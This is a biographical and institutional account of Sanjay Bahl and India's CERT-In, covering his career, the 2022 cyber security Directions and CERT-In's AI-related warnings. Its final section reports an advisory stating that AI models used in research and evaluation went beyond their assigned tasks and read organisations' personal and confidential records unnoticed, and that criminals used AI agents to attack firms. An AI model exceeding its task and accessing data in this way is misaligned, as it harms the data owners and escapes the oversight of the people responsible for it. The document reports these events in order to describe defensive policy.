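# Sanjay Bahl: career and tenure as Director General of CERT-In

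## Career in industry, 1984 to 2016

Sanjay Bahl is an Indian information security executive. Since March 2016 he has headed the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that responds to cyber incidents. Before that he spent about three decades in and around the computer industry. He started in software projects and sales, then ran operations for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's largest IT companies, and later became chief security officer, first of TCS and then of Microsoft's Indian subsidiary.

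CERT-In dates from January 2004 and belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Its legal basis is Section 70B, which Parliament added to the Information Technology Act, 2000, through a 2008 amendment. According to Bharadwaj's *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (2025), CERT-In collects and analyses reports of cyber incidents, issues alerts and forecasts, and gives directions and guidelines on how to respond. In The Week's *We regularly warn of impending threats, says Sanjay Bahl, DG, CERT-In* (2022), Bahl summarised its work as incident response, mitigation and containment, along with drills and training for the people who run other organisations' security.

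India's state police forces, not CERT-In, investigate crimes. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, under the Ministry of Home Affairs, gathers evidence and helps those forces work together across state borders. Bharadwaj notes that many of its functions overlap with CERT-In's. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre covers the computer systems behind banking, power, telecoms, transport and similar sectors, where a failure could damage national security, the economy or public health. It has its own section of the Act, 70A, and is part of a technical intelligence agency that reports to the national security adviser.

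Most of the public information about Bahl's years in industry comes from short biographical notes from institutions and event organisers. Several share whole phrases, which suggests a common original, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had been written independently. The notes describe his posts in some detail but give almost no dates. A magazine notice of January 2008, an interview from about early 2010 and a press release of February 2012 provide dates for the later part of his career. The only date for the earlier part is its starting year, 1984.

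### Early posts and Tata Consultancy Services

Bahl earned a first degree in electrical engineering at Manipal University and a master's degree in systems and management at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, according to *CSO for Microsoft India Brings Risk Management Thought Leadership* (2012), a press release from (ISC)², an international body that certifies security professionals. He also held professional certificates in information security management (CISM) and information technology privacy (CIPP/IT). The release calls him "Mr. Bahl" and mentions no doctorate. Later biographies, including one from NISM, a training institute set up by India's securities regulator, call him "Dr" without naming a university, subject or year.

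His first employers were CMC Ltd in New Delhi, then a state-owned computer company, and PT Infotimur Sistimatama in Jakarta. CMC probably came first, because the biographies tend to list his employers in reverse chronological order and put PT Infotimur before CMC. At both companies he developed and managed large software projects and turnkey projects, in which the supplier hands over a complete working system. He also evaluated products and worked in sales and marketing.

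He held at least three posts at TCS before he took charge of security. As regional manager, he built up the company's operations in the Middle East. As service delivery manager, based in the United Kingdom, he was responsible for TCS's work for clients in 12 European countries. TCS also seconded him to Hughes Tele.com (India), a telephone company, as its chief information officer. The biographies do not give dates for these posts. The Tata group bought Hughes Tele.com at the end of 2002 and then renamed it, so the secondment probably took place before the purchase or soon after it.

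None of the three jobs had a security title, and the biographies do not explain how he moved into the field. By September 2007 he was worldwide chief security officer of TCS, which had a presence in 50 countries.

### Converged security

Bahl made his name at TCS with his work on security convergence, which means managing physical and information security together, usually as part of an organisation's wider risk management. Large organisations had usually kept two departments that had little to do with each other, one for guards, cameras, locks and entry cards and the other for networks and data. Campus Technology's *Converged Security* (2007) argued for combining them because even the best information security cannot protect data if a thief can get into the server room.

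Security Management's *Challenges of Coming Together* (2009) collected cases from security chiefs who had promoted the idea. At one corporation, the physical security staff investigated a server attack that had delayed the annual audit, but they did not share their findings with the IT department, and the company stayed exposed to the same weakness. In the City of Vancouver, the head of IT security, Dave Tyson, merged the two groups when the city was short of money ahead of the 2010 Winter Olympics. After a little training, the physical security staff began to give advice about laptops as they moved around the buildings, and Tyson said laptop theft virtually disappeared. The city also sent the pictures from 700 cameras over a fibre network it already owned, at almost no extra running cost.

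A single department is only one way of doing this. Timothy Williams, then head of global security at Caterpillar, told Security Management that he had also seen companies keep two departments under one senior executive. His own company was setting up a council of everyone with a share of the risk. Tyson, who had written a book in favour of convergence, accepted that full convergence did not suit every organisation. Staff on both sides worried about who would be in charge.

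Bahl's approach to security at TCS covered "all physical, informational, and human aspects of the organization", according to Security Management's *Industry News January 2008* (2008). The magazine credited it with providing layered protection, achieving compliance with several sets of regulations, and lowering the cost of ownership because many parts of the company took part. Layered protection means that someone who gets past one barrier, such as a door, still has to get past another, such as a login. This is particularly important for an outsourcing company because its staff work on other companies' systems and data, and clients' confidential information can be physically taken from an office as well as sent over a network.

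There is no more detailed public description. The notice does not cover who reported to Bahl, what the programme cost, or how many incidents TCS had before and after it. One person who nominated him for an award called TCS "a nearly incident-free IT company", but the magazine did not name this person or give a figure to support the remark.

The award came from the Alliance for Enterprise Security Risk Management, which professional associations had formed in February 2005 to get boards and senior executives to take security risks seriously. Help Net Security's *New Name and Aggressive Plans for Alliance of Three International Security Organizations* (2006) lists the members as ASIS International, which mainly represents physical security managers, and two information security bodies, ISACA and the Information Systems Security Association. By the time of Bahl's award, only ASIS and ISACA remained.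 The alliance gave him its second annual prize for "Excellence in Security Convergence and Contribution to Enterprise Risk Management" at an ISACA conference in Las Vegas in September 2007. The other finalists were Konrad Buczynski, chief security officer of Thales Australia, and James Connor, founder of the American firm N2N Secure. Bahl received seven of the more than 50 nominations, a record.

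The judges came from the two associations. Their criteria included proven savings, lower risk, and a willingness to share results outside the company, so they may have seen figures that the alliance never published. But the alliance existed to promote convergence, and *Security Management* is the magazine of ASIS, one of its two members. The prize is good evidence of how Bahl's peers regarded him in 2007, but weak evidence that TCS became safer.

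Bahl's second award of 2007 was the Microsoft Security Strategist Award, in the category for telecoms, IT and IT-enabled services (such as call centres and back-office processing). No account of the judging is public, but there is some information about another winner, the manufacturer Mahindra & Mahindra. domain-b's *M&M receives Microsoft ''security strategist'' award 2007 for information security* (2007) describes how a top-level committee oversaw the company's security policy and a council from all its sites and functions oversaw its implementation. The company had also obtained certification under the main international standard for managing information security. This suggests that the award recognised how a company organised its security more than any particular technology, which fits what Bahl was doing at TCS. He was working for Microsoft within about two and a half years of the award.

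### Chief security officer of Microsoft India

Bahl moved to Microsoft sometime between late 2007 and early 2010. The earlier limit comes from the alliance's award. The later one comes from an undated interview with Bahl as Microsoft India's chief security officer in Elets eGov, a magazine about technology in government, in which he talks about the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 as a recent event. He was still in the post on 22 February 2012, when (ISC)² announced that he had joined its Asian Advisory Board. *The Week* later called him Microsoft's former "national security officer", a title that appears in neither source from his time there.

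Bahl's title at Microsoft India was similar to the one he had held at TCS, but where he had been responsible for protecting TCS, he now represented Microsoft to outsiders. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he dealt with government, academia, important customers and senior executives on Microsoft's security policies. He also contributed to the company's work on public policy. The Microsoft job was probably more relevant to his later role running a government agency, since it gave him regular dealings with officials.

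Bahl gave the fullest statement of his views from these years in the Elets eGov interview. He said that public safety and security in India had changed greatly over the previous six or seven years, and that the country's size and many languages made the task unusual. He said the government wanted its agencies to share information smoothly enough to support a working emergency response system. He thought investigators had to draw on several disciplines, because useful information could come from the physical world or from computer networks. He argued that India needed a comprehensive security infrastructure, which the public and private sectors should build together.

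His main example of convergence was again Microsoft's own security operation. Three centres, in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, watched more than 700 sites around the world. They used the company's network to monitor 10,000 video cameras, 186,000 staff access accounts and 5,000 other devices, including panic alarms and biometric readers. If one centre went offline, another could take over within minutes. He also described Microsoft's help after the earthquake in Haiti, where the company had online portals running within 24 hours so that aid organisations and civilian and military agencies could exchange information.

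Much of this was salesmanship. The interviewer had asked about Microsoft's products and its projects with the Indian government, and an executive whose company sells to governments can be expected to favour public-private partnership. But the interest in sharing information seems to have been his own. He had practised a version of it at TCS, and in 2022, after he had left industry, he told The Week that defenders needed "greater cohesion and teamwork" because attackers were joining forces.

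The advisory board, a smaller commitment, was one of six volunteer boards that advised (ISC)²'s management on security policy and on training for the profession. The organization's executive director welcomed Bahl, saying he completed the board's coverage of the major Asian countries and knew what the region's markets needed. The same release describes him as a regular speaker who had written papers for industry and academic forums, but it does not give the papers' titles.

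### Consultancy, teaching and the move towards government

The four years between February 2012 and March 2016 are the least documented of Bahl's career. No source says when he left Microsoft. At some point he worked as a consultant, and Indian Masterminds' *India's Cybersecurity Ecosystem Rises to Global Prominence* (2025) describes the work as advice on governance, risk and compliance for large projects. Another biography adds privacy, forensics, investigation and fraud management, and describes some of the projects as national. Neither names a project or a client, so it is unclear how close this work brought him to MeitY or CERT-In.

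Bahl was also an adjunct (part-time or visiting) faculty member at IIIT Delhi, a technical university founded by the Delhi government. The note that records this uses the present tense and also mentions his work at CERT-In, so he held the position after he joined the agency. He may have started earlier, but nothing confirms it, and his courses are not on record.

Bahl taught the security and privacy module of a United Nations training programme for officials, according to NISM, which describes him as a "resource person", the UN's term for an outside expert who teaches a course. The programme, the Academy of ICT Essentials for Government Leaders, teaches policymakers how to use information technology for development. It is the main programme of the Asian and Pacific Training Centre for Information and Communication Technology for Development (APCICT), a regional institute in Incheon, South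 Korea, that opened in June 2006 under the UN's economic and social commission for Asia and the Pacific (APCICT, 2026).

He cannot have done so before 2008, when APCICT launched the academy, and he may have continued after 2016. The current edition of the course book, APCICT's *Information Security and Privacy* (2021), shows the kind of material involved. In terms that a civil servant with no technical background could follow, it explains the main concepts and threats, shows how to develop an information security policy from first draft to revision, and surveys the standards that various countries use.

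Before Bahl, Kamlesh Bajaj had worked on security both for the government, as founder director of CERT-In, and at TCS, as global head of information risk management and managed security services, according to the speakers' biographies in Cisco's *CSO Perspectives* (2008).

No dated source places Bahl at CERT-In before his appointment as Director General in 2016. The biography that mentions IIIT Delhi gives that title in its heading and names Microsoft as his employer before CERT-In, but its text says only that he is "currently with" the agency. This is probably loose wording in a note written after March 2016, although it would also fit an earlier spell as a consultant to CERT-In.

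## Appointment and the agency's work, 2016 to 2025

### Appointment and terms of office

CERT-In had gone almost a year without a full-time head when the government appointed Bahl. Gulshan Rai, the previous Director General, left on 1 April 2015 for the Prime Minister's Office, where he became India's first cyber security chief, as India Writes reported. B J Srinath, a senior government scientist, took charge of the agency the same day while keeping his existing duties. According to Business Standard's *Srinath takes additional charge as DG of CERT-In* (2015), he could make all of a Director General's decisions.

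On 9 March 2016, Business Standard reported near the end of *Ajay Kumar Singhal appointed Commissioner of Railway Safety* (2016) that the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet had approved Bahl for a five-year term. CERT-In then belonged to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, which the government split in July 2016, making MeitY a separate ministry. Rai had worked on the country's cyber security for over two decades, whereas Bahl had spent most of his career in companies. IndianMandarins' *Latest appointment orders (09-03-2016)* (2016) already calls him "Dr Sanjay Bahl", so the title, which his biographies don't explain, predates his time as Director General.

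His five-year term ended in March 2021, but he stayed in the post. No order extending his term or reappointing him is readily available, so the length and conditions of any later term are unclear. The Week interviewed him as Director General in January 2022, and trade associations wrote to him under that title on 5 and 26 May 2022. The software industry association BSA (2022) copied him on another letter on 30 May. NISM's undated biography, which also calls him the current Director General, says he has "around four decades" in the industry. Since he started in 1984, the biography probably dates from the early or middle 2020s.

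Bahl has also served as Controller of Certifying Authorities, the official who licenses and supervises the bodies that issue legally recognised digital signatures. An undated staff list from the Controller's office names him in the post. He held it by October 2025, but his starting date is unclear. He also sits on the academic council of NISM, which worked with CERT-In on an online course in cyber security for the financial sector.

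### Botnets, drills and warnings

The agency's published advice was out of date when Bahl arrived. In a critique from about 2016, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, found that CERT-In's technical guidelines were more than a decade old. One from 2005 covered a version of the Red Hat operating system that the manufacturer had stopped supporting altogether in 2010. The group found no new guidelines since 2011.

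The first large project of Bahl's tenure was the Cyber Swachhta Kendra ("cyber cleanliness centre"), which opened in 2017 to deal with botnets. These are networks of computers, phones and home routers that criminals have infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The centre looks for infected devices, works with internet service providers to alert their owners, and offers free software to remove the infection.

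Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), a government publicity document, reports that by December 2025 the centre covered 98% of India's "digital population" and 1,427 organisations. People had downloaded its removal tools 89.55 lakh (about nine million) times. The document does not define the 98%, which presumably refers to the share of people the centre could alert. These figures do not show how many devices the centre cleaned or how many became infected again.

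CERT-In also issued more warnings. Bahl told a 2019 conference in Mumbai that its alerts, advisories and vulnerability analyses had risen from 276 in 2017 to 436 in 2018, as Brian Pereira reported for the magazine CISO MAG. For 2025, the Press Information Bureau counted 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, though these categories may not exactly match the ones Bahl used.

In his interview with The Week, Bahl devoted much of his account of the job to preparation. CERT-In had held an exercise for the electricity industry with more than 400 people from over 135 organisations. Board members worked through a ransomware attack (one in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment) followed by a temporary collapse of the grid. They had to deal with press and regulators as well as the technical failure. Security chiefs and senior managers had a separate drill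 on keeping their utilities running. Bahl said CERT-In held the exercise because a failure in the power sector could spread to banking, communications, transport and health care.

He also described a platform through which CERT-In and other organisations exchanged threat information automatically and almost in real time. It used two international standards, STIX for describing threats and TAXII for transmitting the descriptions, so that one organisation's computers could use another's warnings directly. This was a more developed form of the information sharing he had argued for at Microsoft.

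Bahl said that after ransomware attacks, some hospitals had discarded their databases and reloaded them from backups, while others had gone back to updating patients' records by hand. He said nobody had given security and privacy much thought "in a wholesome manner". He expected cybercrime to grow because fraudsters would "always be two steps ahead of us". He compared malware to Covid, arguing that an infected computer could infect far more machines than a patient could infect people, though he gave no measured rate of spread for malware.

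### The 2022 Directions

Three months after the interview, on 28 April 2022, CERT-In issued the most disputed order of Bahl's tenure. Section 70B allows the agency to demand information from companies and to give them binding directions. In CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), the agency explained that the records it needed to analyse incidents were sometimes missing or hard to obtain. The 2022 Directions have six clauses:

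- Organisations must synchronise their computers' clocks with the time servers of two government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory. Those with systems in several countries may use another accurate source that agrees with these servers.
- They must report 20 types of incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them or hearing of them.
- They must take action or supply information when CERT-In orders it, in near real time if the order requires that, and must name a contact person.
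- They must keep logs, the automatic records of activity on their computer systems, for a rolling period of 180 days within Indian jurisdiction. They must hand these over when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders it.
- Data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) must record who their customers are. The record includes validated names, addresses and phone numbers, the internet addresses each customer used, the dates of hire and the purpose. Companies must keep it for at least five years after the customer leaves.
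- Cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet providers must keep identity checks and transaction records for five years, in enough detail to reconstruct each transaction.

In 2022 a company or person who did not comply faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, or both. The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees. The six-hour limit replaced the agency's earlier requirement to report "as early as possible".

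CERT-In issued the order, whose typed text does not name Bahl or any other signatory. There is no public evidence of how much of it he drafted, but as head of the agency he received many of the complaints.

### Objections and the government's reply

The first objection came within a week. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade body whose members include Google, Facebook, IBM and Cisco, wrote to Bahl on 5 May to ask for changes and a wider consultation, according to The Hindu's *Global tech industry body seeks revision in India's directive* (2022). It objected to the six-hour reporting deadline, the rule on logs, the broad list of incidents and the requirement to connect to government servers. By comparison, European data protection law allows 72 hours for reporting a breach of personal data.

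Eleven industry bodies, including the US Chamber of Commerce, techUK and Digital Europe, wrote to Bahl on 26 May (Rekhi, 2022, *CERT-In's Requirements May Make it Difficult to do Business in India*). They argued that the rules would make organisations in India less secure and separate the country's approach from that of its allies. Udayavani's *New cyber security rule to make doing business in India tougher* reports that they also warned the burden could make it harder to do business in India. The signatories had an interest in lower costs, but one of them, BSA, supported the order's aim of strengthening cyber security.

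Privacy groups objected to the order itself. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *CERT-In Guidelines on Cybersecurity* called for the agency to recall it, arguing that it raised the risk of state surveillance and made companies keep data longer than necessary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that an international coalition of non-governmental organisations had also asked for its withdrawal.

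A VPN sends a customer's traffic through the provider's server, so websites see the server's address instead of the customer's. Many providers attract customers by promising to keep no record of who used which address, but the fifth clause requires such a record. TechRadar listed Surfshark, Hide.me, NordVPN and Proton VPN among those pulling out of India, and the legal publisher Mondaq added ExpressVPN. A company can still serve Indian customers from servers in other countries, so the rule may have left the authorities with fewer usable records from these firms than they wanted.

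In May, the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, released CERT-In's response to its critics, a set of 44 questions and answers. According to CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, the order did not affect individuals' right to privacy, because the agency would ask for information case by case and have no standing access to it. Only an officer of Deputy Secretary rank or above could demand logs. The agency would use its power to punish "reasonably", when a company had deliberately failed to comply.

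Several answers made the rules easier to follow. The customer-record rule did not cover VPNs that companies run for their own staff. An organisation could first report whatever it knew after six hours and send the rest later. The six-hour deadline applied to incidents that met certain criteria, including severe attacks on public infrastructure, data breaches and incidents affecting human safety.

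But these concessions had a weak legal basis, because CERT-In attached a note saying that the answers were not a legal document and did not alter the Act or the agency's rules. This matters most for logs, which the order requires companies to keep within Indian jurisdiction. One answer allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs in a reasonable time, but the next repeats the requirement to keep them in Indian jurisdiction for firms serving users in India. A company that kept its logs only abroad would be relying on the agency not to enforce the order.

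CERT-In said it had consulted "stakeholders" on a draft of the rules in March 2022, while the Internet Freedom Foundation said there had been no public consultation. Both accounts can be true, since Chandrasekhar said the agency had spoken to those "who run the relevant infrastructure", though EFF noted that he did not name them. Consulting only these operators could have tested whether the rules were technically workable, but it would have given VPN users and privacy groups no say.

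The binding change delayed some deadlines but left all six clauses of the order in place. The order was due to take effect on 27 June 2022. That day, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave micro, small and medium-sized businesses until 25 September to comply with the whole order. Data centres, cloud companies and VPN providers of any size had until the same date to start validating customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The Press Information Bureau (2022) announced the delay the next day.

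SnTHostings, a small provider of VPNs and virtual servers, then challenged the order in the Delhi High Court with legal help from the Internet Freedom Foundation. It argued that the customer-record rules violated its right to trade and its users' right to privacy, and that they exceeded CERT-In's powers under the Act. On 28 September 2022 Justice Yashwant Varma gave the agency four weeks to reply, according to Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules*.

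In its reply, dated 8 December, the government defended the rules mainly as a way to catch criminals. It argued that total anonymity online could "cause havoc" and that only "unscrupulous elements" would hesitate to give basic details about themselves, as MediaNama (2022) reported. This defence goes further than the original explanation, which was about analysing and coordinating the response to incidents. It also bears on the company's third argument, because Section 70B gives CERT-In cyber security functions, while the police investigate crimes. The government could answer that an incident is often also a crime and the same records help with both. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

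### Exemption from the Right to Information Act

In a notification dated 23 November 2023, the Department of Personnel and Training added CERT-In to the Second Schedule of India's Right to Information Act of 2005. The Act lets citizens request records from public bodies, but Section 24 exempts the intelligence and security organisations listed in that schedule. Requests can still succeed if they concern allegations of corruption or human rights violations.

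In September 2025 Kamal Saini asked whether MeitY or its agencies had received complaints about a mobile application called Jugnu, and whether they had taken any action. CERT-In invoked the exemption three days later, giving only "Section 24" as its reason for refusing, and an internal appeal failed within a week. A commissioner at the Central Information Commission upheld the refusal on 17 November 2026 in *Kamal Saini vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information*. He found no material pointing to corruption or a human rights violation, and said a mere allegation would not have been enough.

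The exemption justifiably protects details of an unrepaired weakness or a victim's network, which could help an attacker, but it covers far more, including administrative facts that would carry little risk. For example, CERT-In promised that under the 2022 Directions it would demand customer information only case by case and punish only deliberate failures. A citizen who wants to check those promises can no longer compel the agency to disclose how many demands it has made or how many companies it has prosecuted. Members of Parliament can still question ministers, and courts can require the government to defend the agency's orders.

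### Security audits

Much of CERT-In's influence over ordinary organisations comes through audits by private firms that it approves. The firms inspect an organisation's systems and try to break into them with permission. CERT-In then studies the findings for common weaknesses and issues advice on safer design. By the end of 2025 it had approved 231 firms, and most of the year's audits were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport, according to the Press Information Bureau.

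In July 2025 CERT-In published its Comprehensive Cybersecurity Audit Policy Guidelines. The same year it issued guidance on smart cities, satellite communications, drones and small businesses, so the 2016 complaint that the agency had stopped writing guidelines no longer applies. It is harder to tell whether the audits have made organisations safer, because the government's summary gives the number of auditors but not how many faults they found or how quickly their clients fixed them.

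### What the incident counts measure

Bahl and the government have often cited the number of incidents as a sign of the threat and the agency's workload. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave the figures up to 2019 in an answer to Parliament.

| Year | Incidents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49,455 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 2016 | 50,362 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
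| 2017 | 53,117 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 2018 | 208,456 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 2019 | 394,499 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 2020 | about 11.5 lakh (1,150,000) | Bahl, in The Week |
| 2021, to 15 October | more than 11 lakh (1,100,000) | Bahl, in The Week |
| 2025 | more than 29.44 lakh (2,944,000) | Press Information Bureau |

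The 2025 count is almost 60 times the 2015 count. Attacks on India very probably increased over the decade, but these counts cannot measure the increase. CERT-In defines an incident as any "real or suspected" event that breaks a security policy, and the types it lists as reportable range from attacks on critical infrastructure to fake mobile apps and hijacked social media accounts. A scan of an important network and a ransomware attack that closes a hospital could each count as one incident. The Week reported Bahl's figure for 2021 as the number of "cyberattacks" India had "battled", although in his answer he called them incidents that had been "tracked and reported".

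The total also depends on CERT-In's own detection, because it includes incidents the agency tracks itself as well as those that victims report. A new detection system can therefore raise the count even if attackers do nothing different. The number almost quadrupled between 2017 and 2018, soon after the botnet centre opened. Better detection may explain part of that jump, but the ministry's figures do not separate the two kinds of incident. The 2022 Directions set a deadline for companies to report incidents and a penalty for not complying, which should also have produced more reports. The number of potential targets grew too, as India went from about 25 crore (250 million) internet connections in March 2014 to just over 100 crore in 2025.

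The number of incidents also doesn't measure the agency's work very well. In his 2019 speech, as reported by Pereira, Bahl said CERT-In had carried out a "response activity" every ten minutes in 2015 and was expected to do so every two and a half minutes from 2018. Dividing the minutes in a year by the number of incidents gives almost exactly these rates, so he seems to have counted every incident as a response. At the 2025 total, the agency would have had to respond every 11 seconds. Staff can hardly have investigated most of those incidents, and many of the responses were probably automatic notices. Figures on how long serious attacks lasted, what they cost and how often the same victims were attacked again would be a better measure of CERT-In's performance.

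## AI-enabled attacks and CERT-In's response, 2025 and 2026

These yearly totals do not measure how often attackers used AI. The public evidence on that is a few remarks by Bahl, nearly all from the last three months of 2025, and the warnings and guidance CERT-In published in 2026.

### Bahl's remarks on AI

On 7 October 2025, Bahl told the Global Fintech Festival in Mumbai that attackers were the first to adopt new technology and were already using AI for phishing. He said reasonably attentive people used to recognise phishing emails, but now "even they are being fooled". According to The Week's *AI making phishing attempts more targeted CERT-IN chief* (2025), he expected attacks to keep increasing. He did not say how many phishing emails involved AI.

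At the same session he said that attackers had combined disinformation, website defacement and phishing during Operation Sindoor, India's military strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, and that "there was no material damage to anything". He partly credited the six-hour reporting rule in the 2022 Directions, which he said let CERT-In examine suspicious events as soon as they were reported and alert others. Outsiders can do little to check his claim about the damage because CERT-In is exempt from the Right to Information Act.

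On 29 October CERT-In, its parent ministry and the Ministry of External Affairs briefed journalists from the European Union in New Delhi. IANS's *Over 400 Indian startups powering $20 billion cybersecurity industry* reports that Bahl called AI a double-edged sword that helps both defenders and adversaries. Indian Masterminds reported that CERT-In was using AI to detect and respond to incidents in real time and was developing countermeasures against AI-enabled attacks. The Statesman's *CERT-In hosts foreign journalists for interaction on India's cybersecurity framework* reports that Bahl made the same points to a second group of foreign journalists. Digital India's *CERT-In hosts visiting foreign journalists for an interaction on India's cybersecurity framework* dates that briefing to 12 December.

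Bahl's longest set of answers from this period is in UNI's *India Can Become THE Global Leader in Cybersecurity*, an interview dated 5 December 2025. The news agency distributed it as a press release, so no reporter challenged his answers. Bahl named banking, financial services and fintech as the sector at highest risk. Asked how CERT-In was preparing for threats from AI, quantum computing and automation, he listed its technical guidelines, including one on securing AI systems. He also mentioned a training programme on the same subject, run with the company SISA, and a joint report on AI cyber risk with France's national cybersecurity agency.

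In these remarks Bahl treated AI as a tool that people use to attack or defend. When he spoke of the security of AI systems, he appears to have meant protecting them from attackers. He did not discuss whether developers can keep capable AI systems under control, or what should happen when a system exceeds its instructions. No signed article or foreword by him on AI from 2025 or 2026 is readily available. At the start of 2026 the Director General answered citizens' questions in an official online programme that, according to Digital India, covered common myths and simple security resolutions.

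### The April advisory

On 26 April 2026, CERT-In issued its first major AI warning of the year, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". Frontier AI means the most capable models available at the time. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples. CERT-In said such models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them, and carry out multi-stage attacks with very little human help. Some of the flaws might be unknown to the software's maker. The agency expected attacks to become faster and cheaper, and to require less skill.

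CERT-In urged organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, to check every access request, even from inside their own network, and to rehearse for several large incidents happening at once. It asked less of small businesses, advising them to turn on automatic updates, require a second proof of identity at login, and consider paying an outside company to manage their security.

An advisory does not have the legal force of the 2022 Directions. But *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), by the law firm Khaitan & Co, argued that regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as the standard for judging a company, and that CERT-In had previously required organisations to show that they followed relevant ones. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to emphasise this, and it named no case. In the same month, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called in the heads of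 the banks to discuss AI risks with CERT-In, its parent ministry and the central bank.

### The May blueprint

A month later CERT-In explained its reasoning in the 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, dated 25 May 2026. It argued that AI speeds up the work of finding systems reachable from the internet, looking for flaws in them and writing code to exploit those flaws, so attackers can use a flaw sooner after it is discovered. An organisation that checks its systems only at fixed intervals may leave a flaw open for weeks, far longer than an attacker needs. CERT-In therefore recommended continuous monitoring and much faster repair.

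The reasoning is sound, but the agency gave no measurement of how far the time had fallen, and its deadlines do not follow from any stated calculation:

| Type of flaw | Recommended time to act |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects the most important systems exposed to the internet | 12 hours, "where feasible" |
| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
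| Critical, and affects high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, according to risk |

The targets are not binding. CERT-In called them "indicative" and "encouraged" organisations to carry out the blueprint according to their own risks. An organisation can meet most of them without installing a patch (the manufacturer's fix), for example by disconnecting the affected system. Where no patch exists, the agency suggested temporary measures such as isolating the system or turning off a feature. The blueprint does repeat one binding requirement, the six-hour reporting rule.

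One chapter of the blueprint deals with organisations' own use of AI, including AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on computers with little or no human direction. CERT-In recommended that organisations define what an agent may do, record its actions, and have a way to override it or shut it down in an emergency. It also recommended restricting critical actions that an AI system could take entirely on its own. These recommendations address the control of AI systems more directly than anything Bahl has said in public. CERT-In issued the blueprint as an institution, and the text does not name him or any other author.

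### Exercises, model testing and audits

In June and July 2026 CERT-In held 10 sector-specific exercises, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. ANI's *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) lists power, telecoms, finance, health care and space among the sectors. The exercises averaged about 35 organisations each. The electricity exercise that Bahl described in 2022 was larger, with more than 135 organisations, but the 2026 exercises covered more sectors.

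Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, cited the exercises in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 30 July. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), he also said that CERT-In had deployed AI systems to detect malicious websites, and that the government had issued guidelines for equipment manufacturers on flaws that AI helps attackers find. The number of people who attended the exercises is weak evidence that their organisations would now respond faster.

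*CERT-In AI War Room* (Raj, 2026) reported on 13 July that CERT-In had started an "AI war room" to look for weaknesses in advanced foreign models and to strengthen India's defences.

Between late October and late November, CERT-In added "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines" to the menu of its *Advisories* page. The guidelines extend its older system of approved private auditors to AI systems. The May blueprint had already outlined assessments of AI systems that would look for ordinary software flaws, weaknesses specific to AI, and unsafe or biased outputs. Checking for unsafe or biased outputs goes beyond the usual security audit, which tests whether an intruder can get in.

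### AI agents in Indian systems

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In reported in an advisory it rated "critical" that AI agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The advisory, published on its *Advisories* page, describes two groups of incidents with very different causes.

The first group of incidents involved no criminals. AI companies told CERT-In that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation on the internet. The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the affected organisations had noticed. In every case the AI company discovered the access in an internal review and disclosed it voluntarily. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) described these agents as having strayed out of safety tests, but CERT-In's phrase, "research and evaluation", could cover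 other work too. CERT-In's account does not name the AI companies or the victims, or give the number of either.

Criminals ran the agents in the second group, using publicly available AI tools made for testing security to attack Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found this campaign through its own searches for intruders. The tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours, and several agents could work in parallel. Attackers returned within days to victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses, and the second attack was larger, as The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) also reported.

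The figure of a few hours is the best evidence CERT-In has published for its argument about speed, although it covers the time after a break-in and the blueprint concerned the time before one. Patching quickly may keep an attacker out, but if one gets in, the company also needs staff or software that can react within those few hours.

CERT-In found that the underlying weaknesses in all the recent incidents involving AI agents were conventional. This is encouraging because organisations already know how to fix them, but it also means that the agents needed no exceptional ability to get in.

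The first group exposes a gap in the reporting system that Bahl had praised a year earlier. These organisations had not noticed the access, so they could not report it. CERT-In learned of it only because the AI companies looked for it and chose to report it. If another company did not review its tests, or kept the results to itself, CERT-In would have to find the intrusion on its own. The incidents also fit poorly with Bahl's description of AI as a double-edged sword, since nobody was using the models to attack India. No public comment by Bahl on the incidents is readily available.

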